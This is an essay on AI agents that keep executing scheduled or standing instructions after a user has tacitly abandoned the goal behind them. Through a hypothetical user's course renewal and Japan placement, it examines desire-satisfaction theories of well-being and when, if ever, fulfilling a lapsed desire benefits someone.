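# AI agents carrying out standing instructions after a user's goals have changed

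## What a standing instruction is and how it goes out of date

An AI agent is a program that can act for a person as well as answer questions. It can search, fill in forms, send messages and spend money. Most requests to an agent are finished within minutes, but a standing instruction tells it to act repeatedly or at some later time without further word from the user. For example, a user might ask for a news summary every morning or a flight booking whenever the fare drops below a certain price. Because the agent may act long after the user gave the instruction, the user may by then want something else. Whether an agent benefits someone by finishing a task they no longer want done is a question for the philosophy of well-being as much as for software design.

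### What users can leave running

By late November 2026, ChatGPT could run one-time and recurring tasks, watch for changes, and react to events in other apps, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Paying users can schedule tasks as often as every hour, and on most paid plans a new Gmail message or a post in a Slack channel can trigger one. Free accounts gained the upgraded tool in August, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*. They get at most one run a day and three active tasks, while Pro and Enterprise accounts get fifteen active tasks. One of OpenAI's examples is a reminder of a mother's birthday with the repeat setting at "Never end". OpenAI advises users to pause tasks they no longer need, because a task can count against their allowance even when it posts nothing. It is therefore largely up to users to notice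 when a task has become pointless.

Gemini Spark, Google's agent for subscribers, allowed up to fifty active schedules in July 2026, at intervals from hourly to yearly. It runs in the cloud, so it keeps working while the user's phone is off. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* defines a "task" as the user's high-level goal, such as planning and managing a business trip to London, and a "schedule" as the setting for when the agent acts on it. A schedule keeps the time zone in which the user created it. Someone who flies from New York to Tokyo will therefore keep getting their 7 a.m. briefing at 7 a.m. New York time until they ask for a change, a small and harmless case of an instruction continuing after the circumstances it was meant for have changed.

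Claude, for example, saves the user's prompt as the instructions for a recurring task and runs them at the interval the user chose, each time in a separate session, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. The instructions keep the wording the user approved unless somebody edits them.

Some standing instructions to shopping assistants can spend the user's money. Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's assistant for US customers, accepts recurring orders such as adding pet food to the cart each month, which the customer then reviews and pays for. If a customer asks for a pair of headphones at 30 percent off, the assistant checks the price regularly and can complete the purchase with the customer's default payment method. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, contrasts the monthly cart with Amazon's Subscribe & Save, which ships scheduled items automatically. A household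 can therefore have one standing order that it must approve every month and others that go through without further approval.

Customers can also write conditions into an order. When it launched the assistant, Amazon gave the example of adding a sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the customer has not bought any in the last two months. The second condition is a rough test of whether the customer needs more, since someone who bought sunscreen last month probably has enough. The assistant can check that condition against the customer's purchase history, but it has no similar record of whether the customer still wants sunscreen.

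Single tasks have grown longer too. In July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which the company says can stay with a project for hours. A year earlier, automated tasks in OpenAI's web browser had tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). By August the company was testing a mode for its coding agent, Codex, that would create its own follow-up tasks and keep working until the user put it "to sleep", as Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relayed from Wired. Some users already give agents months to finish a task. *A Reddit user gave an AI agent 6 months and $50,000* (Caswell, 2026) describes a man who gave Claude six months to find him a wife. In that time he could meet someone without Claude's help or decide he no longer wants to marry.

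All these products depend on stored records, and *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines the class by that dependence. An always-on agent's behaviour depends on what it kept from earlier sessions, including open commitments, permissions, credentials and triggers for action, even if it doesn't run continuously. Such an agent can act on a wish the user expressed last winter, which an agent that resets after each task cannot do. Ding and colleagues observe that the authority and freshness of these records were established in the past and are rarely rechecked. They coded 435 works on the subject and found that research concentrates more on how agents accumulate and retrieve these records than on how to govern or discard them.

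### Rosa's two orders

In January Rosa tells her agent to renew her Japanese course, which costs 40 dollars a month, and to get her a place on a residence programme in Japan. She wants both. By June she has lost interest in Japan. She does not dislike it and would not mind going, but she no longer wants to. She does not tell the agent, perhaps because it does not occur to her.

Rosa's story adapts one from Choo's *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025). At twenty-one, Gary loves Japanese culture, wants to live in Japan and joins a Japanese company in the hope of a posting. By his late twenties he no longer wants to live there, but when he is thirty the company sends him for two years anyway. Choo stipulates that Gary is neutral about living in Japan, and adds that one can imagine the posting frustrating none of his other desires, which leaves only the value of getting what he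 once wanted to judge. Rosa is indifferent to her trip for the same reason. If she had come to dread it, the placement would thwart a desire she has now, and few people would call it a favour. Unlike Gary, whose employer required him to go, Rosa has an agent that acts because she told it to, which raises a question of permission that Gary's story lacks.

The two orders go out of date differently. The renewal is paid every month, so the early payments buy something Rosa wants, but the seven from June to December, 280 dollars in all, do not. The agent could stop or ask before each one. The placement can come through only once, and the forms and emails to the programme are all preparation for that. If it comes through after June, the whole result arrives after Rosa has stopped wanting it.

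The renewal was also only a means to what Rosa cared about. She paid for the course to learn Japanese, whereas a person can want a stay in Japan for its own sake. The renewal is also a less clean test of the philosophical question, because it costs her 40 dollars a month that she could spend on things she does want, and that loss is bad for her on almost any theory of what is good for her. To see whether the lapse of her desire matters in itself, we have to imagine that she gets the money back.

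### Four ways for an instruction and a goal to come apart

If Rosa tells the agent to stop renewing the course, any later renewal is plainly an error. Ding and colleagues mention errors of this kind, such as stored credentials that keep granting access after the user meant them to expire, and deletion requests that reach only some of the places where a system keeps a record. These are engineering failures, though, and nobody disputes what the agent should have done.

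Rosa might instead replace the order, asking in April for a Korean course rather than the Japanese one. The agent then has two orders on file and has to treat the newer one as replacing the older. It may fail to do this because, as Ding and colleagues warn, an old summary can override new evidence if the system retrieves it more strongly. Here too Rosa has said what she wants, and the difficulty is getting the system to follow it.

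Or she might forget the instruction but still have the goal. She studies Japanese most evenings and doesn't remember setting up a payment. The charge may puzzle her, and she may sign up for the course a second time, but she still wants what the renewal buys.

The remaining case, and the one at issue here, is that Rosa gives up the goal without telling the agent to drop it. This is a tacitly abandoned goal. Her order to renew the course is now a stale instruction, one still in force in the system after the goal behind it is gone. She may have forgotten the order, or she may remember it and keep putting off the cancellation or assume that the agent will somehow notice.

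This case is hard because the agent may see nothing unusual. Its file contains an order from January and no message since. The file would look the same if Rosa still wanted the course, whether she had forgotten the order or remembered it and had nothing to add. Real goals are also less clear-cut than Rosa's. People skip lessons for two months and then go back to them, and in the meantime they may not know whether they have given up. The example avoids this uncertainty because Rosa has lost interest completely, as Gary has in Choo's example.

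### The desire theory and the timing question

Whether the agent benefits Rosa by carrying on depends on what makes things good for people. Some philosophers list goods, such as knowledge, pleasure and friendship, and hold that a person benefits at the times when they have them. If Rosa went on learning Japanese in July, these philosophers could count the knowledge as good for her whatever she wanted. The desire theory of well-being holds that a person's life goes better when what they desire comes about. In Choo's strict version, a person benefits non-instrumentally if and only if a desire of theirs is satisfied, and a desire is satisfied if and only if the desired state of affairs obtains.

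"Non-instrumentally" excludes benefits that come through something else. Rosa might go to Japan, make a friend there and fall in love with the language again. Those would be good effects of going, but we don't need a theory about her desire in January to explain them. The open question is whether getting the place is itself a benefit to her because she once wanted it. Choo explains that the theory is appealing because it captures the idea that what is good for a person must not alienate them. It is also close to how people use agents, which mostly have to work from what their users have asked for.

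In the desire theory, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants actually happens, whether or not they feel satisfied or know about it. In two examples adapted from Choo, a musician who wants people to listen to her songs and love them benefits when they do, even if she never hears of it, and someone whose friends make fun of him behind his back is harmed even though he never finds out. Similarly, if Rosa still wants the placement, her desire is satisfied once the place is hers, even if she is asleep and reads the email a week later. A false confirmation would not satisfy her desire, however much it pleased her. Choo cites two desire theorists, Chris Heathwood and Forrester, who also require the person to believe that they are getting what they want, but he sets their versions aside as departures from the standard view. The disagreement matters more than usual for unattended work, since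 a user may never learn of much that an agent does.

When a desire and its object exist together, it is easy to say when the person benefits. Rosa wants the course in February and has it in February, so she benefits in February. The timing question is when, if ever, a person benefits if they desire something at one time and it comes about at another. Choo writes *t*<sub>d</sub> for the time of the desire and *t*<sub>o</sub> for the time at which the desired thing obtains. For Rosa's placement, *t*<sub>d</sub> begins in January and ends at some point before June, and *t*<sub>o</sub> comes after that. She has no place in Japan during *t*<sub>d</sub>, and by the time she has it at *t*<sub>o</sub> she no longer wants it, so neither looks much like a time at which something went well for her. Some philosophers place the benefit at one of these times, some place it at the two combined, and others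 deny that she benefits at all.

### Benefit, permission and doubt

Even if the placement does nothing for Rosa, it doesn't follow that the agent was wrong to secure it. People often give orders that do them no good, and a travel agent who books a dull holiday on a client's instructions has not overstepped. The travel agent has authority, which is the user's permission for an agent to act on the user's behalf, whether or not the act benefits the user. An agent can also benefit a user without authority. If the agent enrolled Rosa, unasked, in a pottery class that she turned out to have been longing for, it would have done her some good but still spent her money without permission.

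Merchants and card companies have practical reasons to care about what an agent is authorised to do. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* points out that a single set of instructions can lead to purchases weeks or months later. If the customer then changes the instruction or disputes a charge, someone has to be able to establish what the agent was allowed to do at the time. EMVCo, a technical body of the card industry, has put ongoing authorisation on its agenda. A good enough log would show that Rosa ordered the renewals in January and never withdrew the order, but not whether she wanted the course. Whether the order amounts to permission in June is disputed.

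When the agent cannot tell whether Rosa still has her goal, it must act under uncertainty, and no view about benefit or authority settles by itself what it should do. If stale renewals do people no good, an agent has a reason to avoid them, but halting every renewal that might be stale would also cut off users who still want their lessons. The agent can ask, but that interrupts people who mostly have nothing new to tell it. Current products ask at some points and not at others. In ChatGPT, a step that sends a message or changes data in another app may wait for the user's approval, whereas Amazon's assistant can let a price order go through without asking. Such an approval covers only one action, so Rosa could approve a 40-dollar charge without considering whether she still has her goal.

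## The view that finishing an abandoned task does the user no good

Suppose Rosa's agent succeeds, and in July an email confirms her place on the residence programme, six months after she asked for it and some weeks after she stopped wanting it. Several desire theorists would say that this does her no good. Heathwood (2005) argues in *The Problem of Defective Desires* that a desire is satisfied only if the person gets the thing while still wanting it. Someone who wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, when he no longer wants it, has not had his desire for fame satisfied.

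Heathwood uses this requirement to explain why getting what we wanted can disappoint us. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared many of the things people most want to Dead Sea apples, "mere dust and ashes in the eating". Heathwood's example is a gadget that someone orders after a night of infomercials and no longer wants when it arrives. The delivery does the buyer no good, but it would have if he had still wanted the gadget. An agent that waits months for a price to fall before buying will sometimes buy things the user no longer wants when they arrive.

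### Two views that agree about Rosa

Concurrentism is the view that a person benefits from getting what she wants only if she wants it at the time she gets it. In the notation introduced earlier, *t*<sub>d</sub>, the time of the desire, and *t*<sub>o</sub>, the time at which its object obtains, must be the same. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, calls this the "time of both" view and thinks it is the best one available to a desire theorist. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, also defends it. He and Heathwood would agree that getting the place did Rosa no good, but they would describe her case differently. Heathwood would say her January desire was never satisfied, because the place came too late. Forrester calls a desire satisfied if its object obtains at any time, so he would say hers was satisfied without benefiting her.

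Choo's no-future time-of-desire view is more permissive. A person benefits at *t*<sub>d</sub> if the desired thing happens before or during the desire, but does not benefit at all if it happens only after the desire has gone. Despite the view's name, a desire about the future can still benefit someone who holds it until the desired thing happens. If Rosa had still wanted the place in July, she would have benefited then.

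To show why desires about the past should count, Choo describes Helen, who sang karaoke with friends at university and did not care whether she sang well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously, looks at old photographs and wants to have sung well on those evenings. She doesn't know whether she did. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at fifty. He compares two lives in which young Helen sang equally well, but the older Helen cares about it in only one. The Helen who cares seems better off, so he argues that the benefit can't be a side effect of the good singing.

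Concurrentists have to deny this, since the singing and the wish are decades apart. Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, finds the same fault in what he calls strong concurrentism, using a case from Phil Bricker. A man reaches every goal of his youth and in old age looks back on them all with disgust. Sarch thinks any desire theorist should agree that the man is worse off for coming to wish he had lived differently, but a strong concurrentist cannot count desires about the past, whether fulfilled or frustrated.

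The two views therefore differ over some of Rosa's possible desires, but not over the one she abandoned.

| When the desired thing happens | Rosa's case | Concurrentism | No-future view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the desire | In July she hopes the agent's emails to the programme in March were polite, and they were | No benefit | Benefit in July |
| During the desire | She wants the place in April and gets it in April | Benefit in April | Benefit in April |
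| After the desire | She gets the place in July, having lost interest by June | No benefit | No benefit |

Bradley had described the no-future view in 2016 under the name "later desire" and thought it nearly as plausible as concurrentism. He also found a difficulty for both views in the case of a baseball fan who is stranded in Antarctica and has lost track of the month. She wants the Yankees to win the World Series, and they win it in October. On the no-future view she is benefiting if it is November but not if it is September, and on concurrentism she benefits only in October. Bradley finds it hard to believe that how well she is doing depends on the month.

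He concludes that desire may not explain well-being, and that things go well for a person at a time only if they are enjoying something then. On this view, Rosa would benefit from whatever she enjoyed in Japan, but her having wanted to go in January would add nothing to that benefit.

### Why Gary has to be neutral

Choo's main example against a benefit is Living in Japan. Gary longs to live in Japan at twenty-one, but his company only posts him there at thirty, when he no longer wants to go. Choo judges that living there did not in itself make Gary better off, since it was still years away when he wanted it and he had lost the desire by the time he moved. Bradley makes a similar point about a girl who wants to be an astronaut and becomes one as an adult. He thinks nobody would say that she had a wonderful childhood because she later became an astronaut.

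Several other examples in this debate involve people whose desires have changed. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), Heathwood discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's problem of changing desires, using the case of a man who has wanted all his life to hear rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, his taste changes to easy listening. Heathwood objects that if the old desire counted, we would have to "force-feed people things they no longer want". In *Desire-Satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (2013), Dorsey describes someone who plans to climb Mount Everest, comes to hate the idea and is then forced to climb it.

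Most people would say that neither man is better off, but the examples do not show why. One misses the music he now prefers and the other endures something he now dislikes, and either loss might outweigh a real but smaller benefit from satisfying the old desire. Choo removes that explanation by making Gary neutral about Japan and stipulating that the posting does not deprive him of anything else he wants. If satisfying a desire he no longer has were even slightly good for him, Gary's life should seem slightly better for the posting, but it does not seem so to Choo.

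Choo reports that when he shows people the cases of Helen and Gary, they often share his intuitions, at least if they are already sympathetic to desire theories or count satisfied desires among the good things in life. He gives no figures and admits that some people disagree. He adds that philosophers who write on the subject have usually judged only one kind of case, either desires about the past or desires about the future, so it is unclear how many accept his whole view.

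Only the verdict on Gary matters for Rosa's case. Choo can cite half a dozen philosophers who have made similar claims about future desires. Still, a theory needs more support than a reaction to one invented employee, and Choo offers a second argument based on general principles.

### Two principles that leave no time for a benefit

Many people are drawn to the desire theory because they think nothing can be good for a person who is indifferent to it. Philosophers call this the resonance constraint. Under Dorsey's synchronic version, something can benefit a person at a given moment only if they want it at that moment. Without this version, a theorist could say that the place in Japan is good for Rosa in July even though she doesn't care about it then. Desire theorists object to the same kind of claim when someone tells a person who is indifferent to knowledge or opera that it is good for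 her anyway.

The other principle, which Choo calls the all-conditions-met principle, comes from the philosopher Eden Lin. It holds that a person receives a benefit at a given time only if every necessary condition for receiving it has been met by then. Choo's analogy is an academic who is not tenured yet because her university will not approve her tenure until next month. Forcehimes (2019), in *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, illustrates Lin's idea with a baby who will one day have a child but is not yet a parent.

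Lin also argues, as Forcehimes explains, that if someone is receiving a benefit now, it cannot still be a matter of chance whether she receives it. In January the programme might still have turned Rosa down, so she could not already have been benefiting from getting in.

According to desire theorists, something does Rosa good only if she wants it and it comes about.

1. By the synchronic resonance constraint, she can benefit only while she wants the place, which is between January and some point before June.
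2. By the all-conditions-met principle, she can benefit only once she has both wanted the place and got it, which is from July onwards.
3. No time falls in both periods, so there is no time at which she benefits.

Helen passes both tests. The singing was over long before she came to care about it, so both conditions are met as soon as she forms the wish, and she has the wish at that moment. Choo uses this to answer the complaint that it is odd to treat the past and the future differently. He concedes that his view is less simple than some of its rivals, but the difference follows from the two principles, so he did not have to add a special rule for it.

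Dorsey objects that the all-conditions-met principle seems to place a benefit at a time when Gary no longer cares about living in Japan, since by thirty he has both wanted to live there and got there. Choo replies that the principle states only a necessary condition, so Gary's meeting it at thirty does not show that he benefits. But Lin's principle is also compatible with the later-time view, on which Rosa would benefit in July, and Forcehimes notes that Lin does not choose between that view and concurrentism. Someone who rejects the synchronic resonance constraint therefore has no reason from Lin's principle to deny that Rosa benefits in July.

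Lin questions Dorsey's rule by comparing it with a stricter one, that an event benefits a person only if they desire it when it happens. The stricter rule also sounds like a demand for resonance, yet some desire theorists reject it and still accept resonance. Lin asks why others shouldn't reject Dorsey's rule in the same way. Choo answers that resonance supports Dorsey's rule but not the stricter one. A future life in Japan can appeal to Gary at twenty-one, so resonance does not require his desire to last until he gets there. It does rule out his benefiting at a time when that life no longer appeals to him. Bradley, by contrast, finds the stricter rule plausible, so he recommends concurrentism to anyone who wants to keep a desire theory.

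The argument also moves from the claim that Rosa benefits at no time to the claim that she doesn't benefit at all. She might benefit over her life as a whole, or benefit but not at any particular time. Choo rules out the first possibility because nobody in these cases holds the desire throughout their life. The second is harder to rule out. Dorsey mentions a view he calls "concurrentism lite", on which satisfying a future desire can benefit someone but not at any particular time, though he thinks it leaves too many benefits without a time.

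Choo argues that the desire and its object both occur at particular times, so it would be strange if the benefit did not. He adds that Gary does not seem to benefit even timelessly. This is the weakest point in the argument, because it relies again on the intuition that the principles were supposed to supplement. Someone who thinks the posting made Gary's life slightly better, but cannot say when, still has to explain how that is possible, but her view is not contradictory.

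Forrester reaches his verdict on July by asking how much a person benefits. He holds that the benefit at any time equals the strength of the desire at that time:

*B*(*t*) = *S*(*t*)

Suppose the place had arrived in April, when the strength of Rosa's desire for it was 8 on some scale, and her desire had then fallen to 3 in May and 0 in June. Her benefit would have fallen by the same amounts, although she had the place throughout. The place actually arrives in July, when her desire is already 0, so her benefit is 0 too. Forrester argues that if the benefit didn't match the strength of the desire, something other than the person's own attitudes would have to explain the difference, and a desire theorist should be reluctant to allow that.

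The formula leaves open whether Rosa benefited in January, when her desire was strong. The time-of-desire view allows that she did, but Forrester argues against this with the case of someone who never has what she wants while she wants it. His case is abstract, but we can picture a woman who longs for the country while she lives in the city and for the city once she has moved to the country. She has each of these at some time, so if the benefit came at the time of the desire, she would have been benefiting all along. Forrester thinks she has never benefited, because for him well-being is about "getting what you want when you want it".

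### Work the user never hears about

Forrester also sets an awareness requirement, which bears directly on agents working in the background. Under it, a person benefits at *t* only if they are aware at *t* that what they desire is the case and aware that they desire it. He means conscious knowledge, so a lucky guess is not enough. To benefit, Rosa would have to want the place, have it and know that she has it, all at the same time.

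Forrester's main example is an author in a repressive country who gives his manuscript to a friend to smuggle abroad. The book is published and readers admire it, but the author never finds out, and Forrester judges that he does not benefit. In a preprint of *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester gives the story two endings. In one, the author stops caring about the book before it is published and is indifferent when he hears of its publication. In the other, he still cares but never hears. Forrester sees no benefit to the author in either ending and no reason to prefer one to the other.

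On this view, an agent can finish a task before its user's goals change and still do the user no good. Suppose the programme accepts Rosa in April, while she still wants to go, and the agent records the acceptance in a log that she doesn't open until July. An ordinary concurrentist would say that she benefited in April and May. On Forrester's view she never benefited, because she no longer wanted the place by the time she learned she had it. The April acceptance is therefore worth no more to her than one in July that the agent reported immediately.

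But she does not need a report on everything the agent does. In February she knows she has her Japanese lessons because she attends them, whether or not she hears about the payment.

Forrester supports the requirement with an example of twins, Ann and Beth, who both want their town to refurbish its park. The work is under way, but only Ann knows. Forrester says Ann seems better off, though the twins' other desires are the same. A critic might answer that people usually also want to know whether they have got what they want, so Beth has a frustrated desire that Ann doesn't. Forrester replies with an example of a dog that wants its owner home and doesn't know she is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it cannot want to know anything, yet it seems no better off until it finds her.

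Choo gives the example of a musician who never learns that people love her songs. Anyone who thinks she benefits must reject the awareness requirement, but can still be a concurrentist and deny that Rosa gains anything in July.

By 2006 Heathwood had moved further from the standard theory than Forrester. He came to prefer a version in which a person benefits from believing that they are getting what they want, whether or not they are. Rosa could then have benefited all spring from confidently expecting a place in Japan. The acceptance in July would not change that benefit, and neither would a rejection. In Heathwood's account, old desires matter only as evidence of what the person wants now or will want later. The agent would have reason to consult the January order as a clue to Rosa's present wishes, but not to fulfil it for the sake of the wish she had then.

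### Distance in time and distance in space

The main objection to concurrentism starts from a claim most desire theorists accept, that distant events can be good or bad for a person. Choo imagines that he is in Singapore and wants his wife, an astronaut on the moon, not to cheat on him. If she does, that is bad for him despite the distance. Dorsey and the philosopher Duncan Purves ask why a gap in time should matter if a gap in space does not.

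Purves asks why it should matter when something happens if it can satisfy a person's desire without that person ever experiencing it. Forrester can reject the premise because he thinks a person must be aware of something to benefit from it. Choo's moon example avoids this reply because it concerns only location, and a husband in Singapore can learn by radio what is happening on the moon.

Bradley once made the objection himself but later rejected it. He argues that people have a notion of how well they are doing at a time, but not of how well they are doing at a place. Voters understood Ronald Reagan when he asked in 1980 whether they were better off than four years before, but hardly anyone says "I am well-off here", except perhaps about a part of the body. Bradley thinks that someone who asks how their life is going now can reasonably look only at what is happening now.

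Choo answers that Bradley has merged the question of when a person benefits with the question of whether they can benefit from something that happens at another time. The corresponding questions about space are clearly separate. It may make little sense to ask where the husband in Singapore is harmed, but he can certainly be harmed by something on the moon. Likewise, the fact that benefits occur at particular times does not imply that the desire and its object must occur at the same time. Choo seems right about this. Bradley can still insist that how things are going now depends only on what is happening now, but Helen's case calls that claim into question.

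Choo thinks his view survives the objection because his reasoning does not depend on the length of the gap. He holds that Gary would have gained nothing even if he had lost interest only the day before his flight, because what he had wanted would no longer have appealed to him by the time both conditions were met. The comparison with space shows at most that a gap in time does not rule out a benefit. To show that Rosa receives one, a critic would have to reject one of the two principles or argue that a benefit need not occur at any particular time.

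A related complaint is that a theory of well-being ought to give weight to desires about the future because people have so many of them. Bradley used to press this point too but is now unsure whether it is an objection or only a curious consequence. Choo replies that the number of these desires is no reason to give them weight. If a drug made people care very little about the present, the few desires they still had about it would matter as much as before. The complaint also has less force because a desire about the future counts in the ordinary way if the person still has it when the desired thing arrives.

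Wills are a harder case because most people think they should respect the wishes of the dead, who no longer want anything. Forrester sees it as an advantage of concurrentism that it rules out benefits and harms after death. Choo also denies that events after death can benefit anyone, so he needs another explanation for the duty. He points to Dorsey's proposal that the reasons come from friendship, and leaves the full account to later work. If he is right, people can have good reason to carry out a wish even when doing so no longer benefits the person who had it, and an agent might have such a reason to continue with Rosa's application.

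## The view that finishing an abandoned task can still benefit the user

Other desire theorists would say that the place on the programme does Rosa some good, because she wanted one in January and gets one in July. The standard desire theory doesn't require her to be pleased about it or even to hear of it, and these philosophers see no better reason to require that she still want it. They disagree with one another about when she benefits.

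### A benefit in January

In Dorsey's Everest case, at 10 a.m. on 12 January 2010, a man wants to climb the mountain during 2012. In 2011 he loses the desire and comes to dislike the idea, but in 2012 circumstances force him to make the climb. It is hard to say when the climb could have benefited him, because in 2012 he doesn't value it and in January 2010 it was two years away. A critic might conclude that he benefits at no particular time, and that a desire theory therefore can't explain how someone has a good day or a bad year.

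Dorsey answers with the time-of-desire view, on which something is good for a person at exactly the times they desire it, provided it happens at some point. The climb is therefore good for the man from 12 January 2010 until he stops wanting it. His aversion in 2012 counts against the climb, so whether it makes his life better overall depends on how the old desire compares with the new dislike. Rosa has none of the aversion that makes the Everest case look absurd, so there is nothing to weigh against her old desire. She benefits from January until she loses interest.

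Dorsey argues partly by comparing distance in time with distance in space. He draws support from Derek Parfit's example of an exile who wants to be a successful parent but never learns how his children turn out. If his efforts fail, that seems bad for him even though he doesn't know. Parfit asks how it could then matter whether he is dead when they fail, since death only ensures that he will never find out.

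Dorsey also has an example much closer to Rosa's. Richard Brandt's six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, and Brandt thinks nobody planning for the boy's welfare needs to consider this wish. Dorsey agrees about the ordinary case, because the wish will probably fade and at fifty the son may prefer a detective novel and a glass of bourbon. But suppose the father knows that his son will be indifferent at fifty, that the boy strongly wants the ride regardless, and that the father can arrange it now. Dorsey thinks arranging it would fulfill the boy's wish and make him better off.

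Dorsey's example is the same kind of case as Choo's Gary, who was posted to Japan after he had stopped caring about it, yet the two philosophers reach opposite conclusions. Some of the difference may arise because Choo asks us to look back from age thirty, when the desire is gone, while Dorsey asks us to look forward from age six, when it is vivid. Readers may also be responding to the child's delight at being promised a ride, which he would feel whether or not anyone kept the promise. Neither example seems strong enough to outweigh the other.

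Richard Chappell (2013), in *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires*, gives another argument for the earlier date. He doubts that benefits need a date at all. If they do, he thinks that asking when Rosa benefits amounts to asking whether the place is worth having for the sake of Rosa as she was in January or as she is in July. The January Rosa wanted the place, so on this reasoning the benefit is hers. Chappell accepts that when someone's desires at two times conflict, there is a real trade-off, because the same outcome can be good for the person at one time and bad for the person at the other.

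The time-of-desire view offers less support for the course renewals, which were only a means to learning Japanese. If Rosa no longer attends the lessons, paying another 40 dollars does not help her learn it, so the renewal does not benefit her even if fulfilling an abandoned desire counts as a benefit. An agent can secure her placement, but on this view that benefits her only if she goes, because her January desire was to live in Japan.

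### How July can matter to January

On the view defended in Bruckner (2013), *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, the July email could make an earlier time better for the user without changing the past. Bruckner begins with desires that take time to fulfil. Suppose Rosa wants to read a Japanese novel from cover to cover. Her desire is fulfilled over weeks of reading, and Bruckner would say that she benefits during those weeks. He thinks that once we allow desire satisfaction this much "temporal thickness", we also have to allow longer gaps between a desire and its fulfilment, until a desire can be fulfilled well after the person has lost it and still have made the earlier time better.

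The last step is the doubtful one. Rosa still wants to finish while she is reading, so a concurrentist can say that she benefits for weeks and that a reader who has lost interest doesn't benefit at all. The view is harder to accept if Rosa stops caring ten pages from the end and finishes out of habit. The concurrentist then has to say that she may have benefited from reading while she wanted to be reading, but that her desire to read the whole book did her no good, however long she had it, because it ended ten pages before the book did.

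Bruckner also compares satisfied desires with events whose descriptions depend on what happens later. In an example that Choo reports, a shooting counts as a killing only if the victim dies of the wound. If the shot is fired on Monday and the victim dies on Friday, the death makes it true that Monday's shot was a killing, without affecting the bullet. Similarly, if someone says on Monday that there will be a sea battle the next day, whether the statement is true depends on what the fleets do on Tuesday. The acceptance in July likewise determines only whether the desire Rosa had in January came true, and doesn't change her moods or plans at that time.

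Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, objects that the daily well-being of a former self is in the past and "beyond alteration". But Bruckner need not claim that the email altered Rosa's well-being in January. If the programme was going to accept her, January was better for her all along, although nobody could have known it. This answers the charge of backward causation, but it remains just as odd that her well-being in January depended on a decision the programme had yet to make.

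Some descriptions apply to a past event because of what followed, as when an act counts as a killing because the victim later died. Others apply only once every condition is met. For example, an academic doesn't have tenure until the university approves it. Choo thinks getting what one wants is more like getting tenure, but we can't tell from these examples alone which kind of description "benefits" is.

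Choo has a sharper argument against Bruckner. Suppose Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be. Bruckner holds that her desire is already satisfied in 2025, because it is already true that she will be pregnant. Choo replies that in 1999 it was also true that she would one day have this desire and that it would be fulfilled. If truths about the future are enough, she was benefiting in 1999, before she had the desire. Choo asks why a benefit can depend on a future pregnancy but not on a future desire. Dorsey's requirement that a benefit appeal to the person when she receives it suggests an answer, since Eve cared about becoming pregnant in 2026 when it was 2025 but not in 1999.

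Bradley raises a different objection with the example of Kate, a pianist who practises hard through September and plays superbly at a concert at the end of the month. He finds it natural to say at the concert that her work is benefiting her now, and strange to say that the concert made her better off while she was practising. If it had, her practice would hardly have been a sacrifice. Dorsey replies that Kate sacrificed something however well she played, because she gave up films, dinners and evenings with friends that she wanted. On balance, September was worse for her only if she wanted those things more than she wanted to play well.

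Dorsey suspects that people who still resist are judging September by how it felt, which a desire theorist shouldn't do. Bruckner likewise traces some objections to hedonistic intuitions, which count only how a life feels. That explanation doesn't fit Choo, who accepts that people can benefit from things they never hear about but still sees no benefit to Gary.

Bradley also holds that the value of a time for a person depends only on what happens during that time. Dorsey separates the value of a time from how well someone is doing then, so he could say that the event happens in July but is good for Rosa in January. This makes the view consistent with Bradley's principle, though someone who finds it strange that Rosa was already benefiting in January will probably find the distinction strange too.

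Velleman explains how old desires could matter without affecting anyone's past well-being. He thinks the value of a life depends on its story as well as on how well each moment goes. In one of his examples, ten troubled years of marriage either end in divorce and a happy second marriage or lead to happiness with the same partner. The days could be equally good in both lives, but he prefers the life in which the couple stays together because their early struggle was not wasted. He suggests that fulfilling a desire may matter more when someone has struggled for it than when they have invested nothing in it.

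That gives a mixed result for Rosa's placement. If she spent her spring evenings learning Japanese characters, going to Japan might redeem the effort. But the agent filled in the forms and wrote to the programme, so the acceptance itself rewards little of her own work. She may also feel that her interest in Japan ended in May, and it isn't obvious that her life makes a better story if an agent continues to pursue that interest for her.

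### A benefit in July, or at both times together

On Lin's later-time view, a person benefits when the desire or its object occurs, whichever is later, so Rosa begins to benefit in July. Forcehimes explains the view's appeal with a case in which you hope today that a journal will accept your paper tomorrow. The journal accepts it, but by then you have lost the desire because of depression. If you benefit at all, you seem to benefit tomorrow, because the paper has not yet been accepted today. Lin argues only that this view is the best option for a desire theorist who wants to count desires that never overlap in time with their objects.

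Defenders of the view also need to explain when the benefit stops. In Lin's final version, a person goes on benefiting until the last moment when they have either the desire or its object. Rosa would therefore start benefiting in July and continue for as long as she holds the place. Forcehimes argues that this creates a problem about how much she benefits.

Suppose her desire had a strength of 8 and she holds the place for ten months. If she receives 8 units of benefit every month, the total is 80, the same as for someone who wanted the place just as much and never stopped. Forcehimes makes the point with a five-year-old who reads a book about space travel and faintly hopes that there is life elsewhere in the universe. If there is, she gains one unit a day, or over 25,000 by the age of seventy-five, even if she drops the hope the day after forming it.

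The alternative is to spread the 8 units over the ten months, at 0.8 a month. But if the programme closed after five months, each of those months would be worth 1.6, so the closure would make July better for her. Her gain in July would also depend on an event that might still not happen, which conflicts with Lin's own rule against benefits that still depend on chance. Forcehimes concludes that the later-time view cannot plausibly connect the size of a benefit with the strength of the desire.

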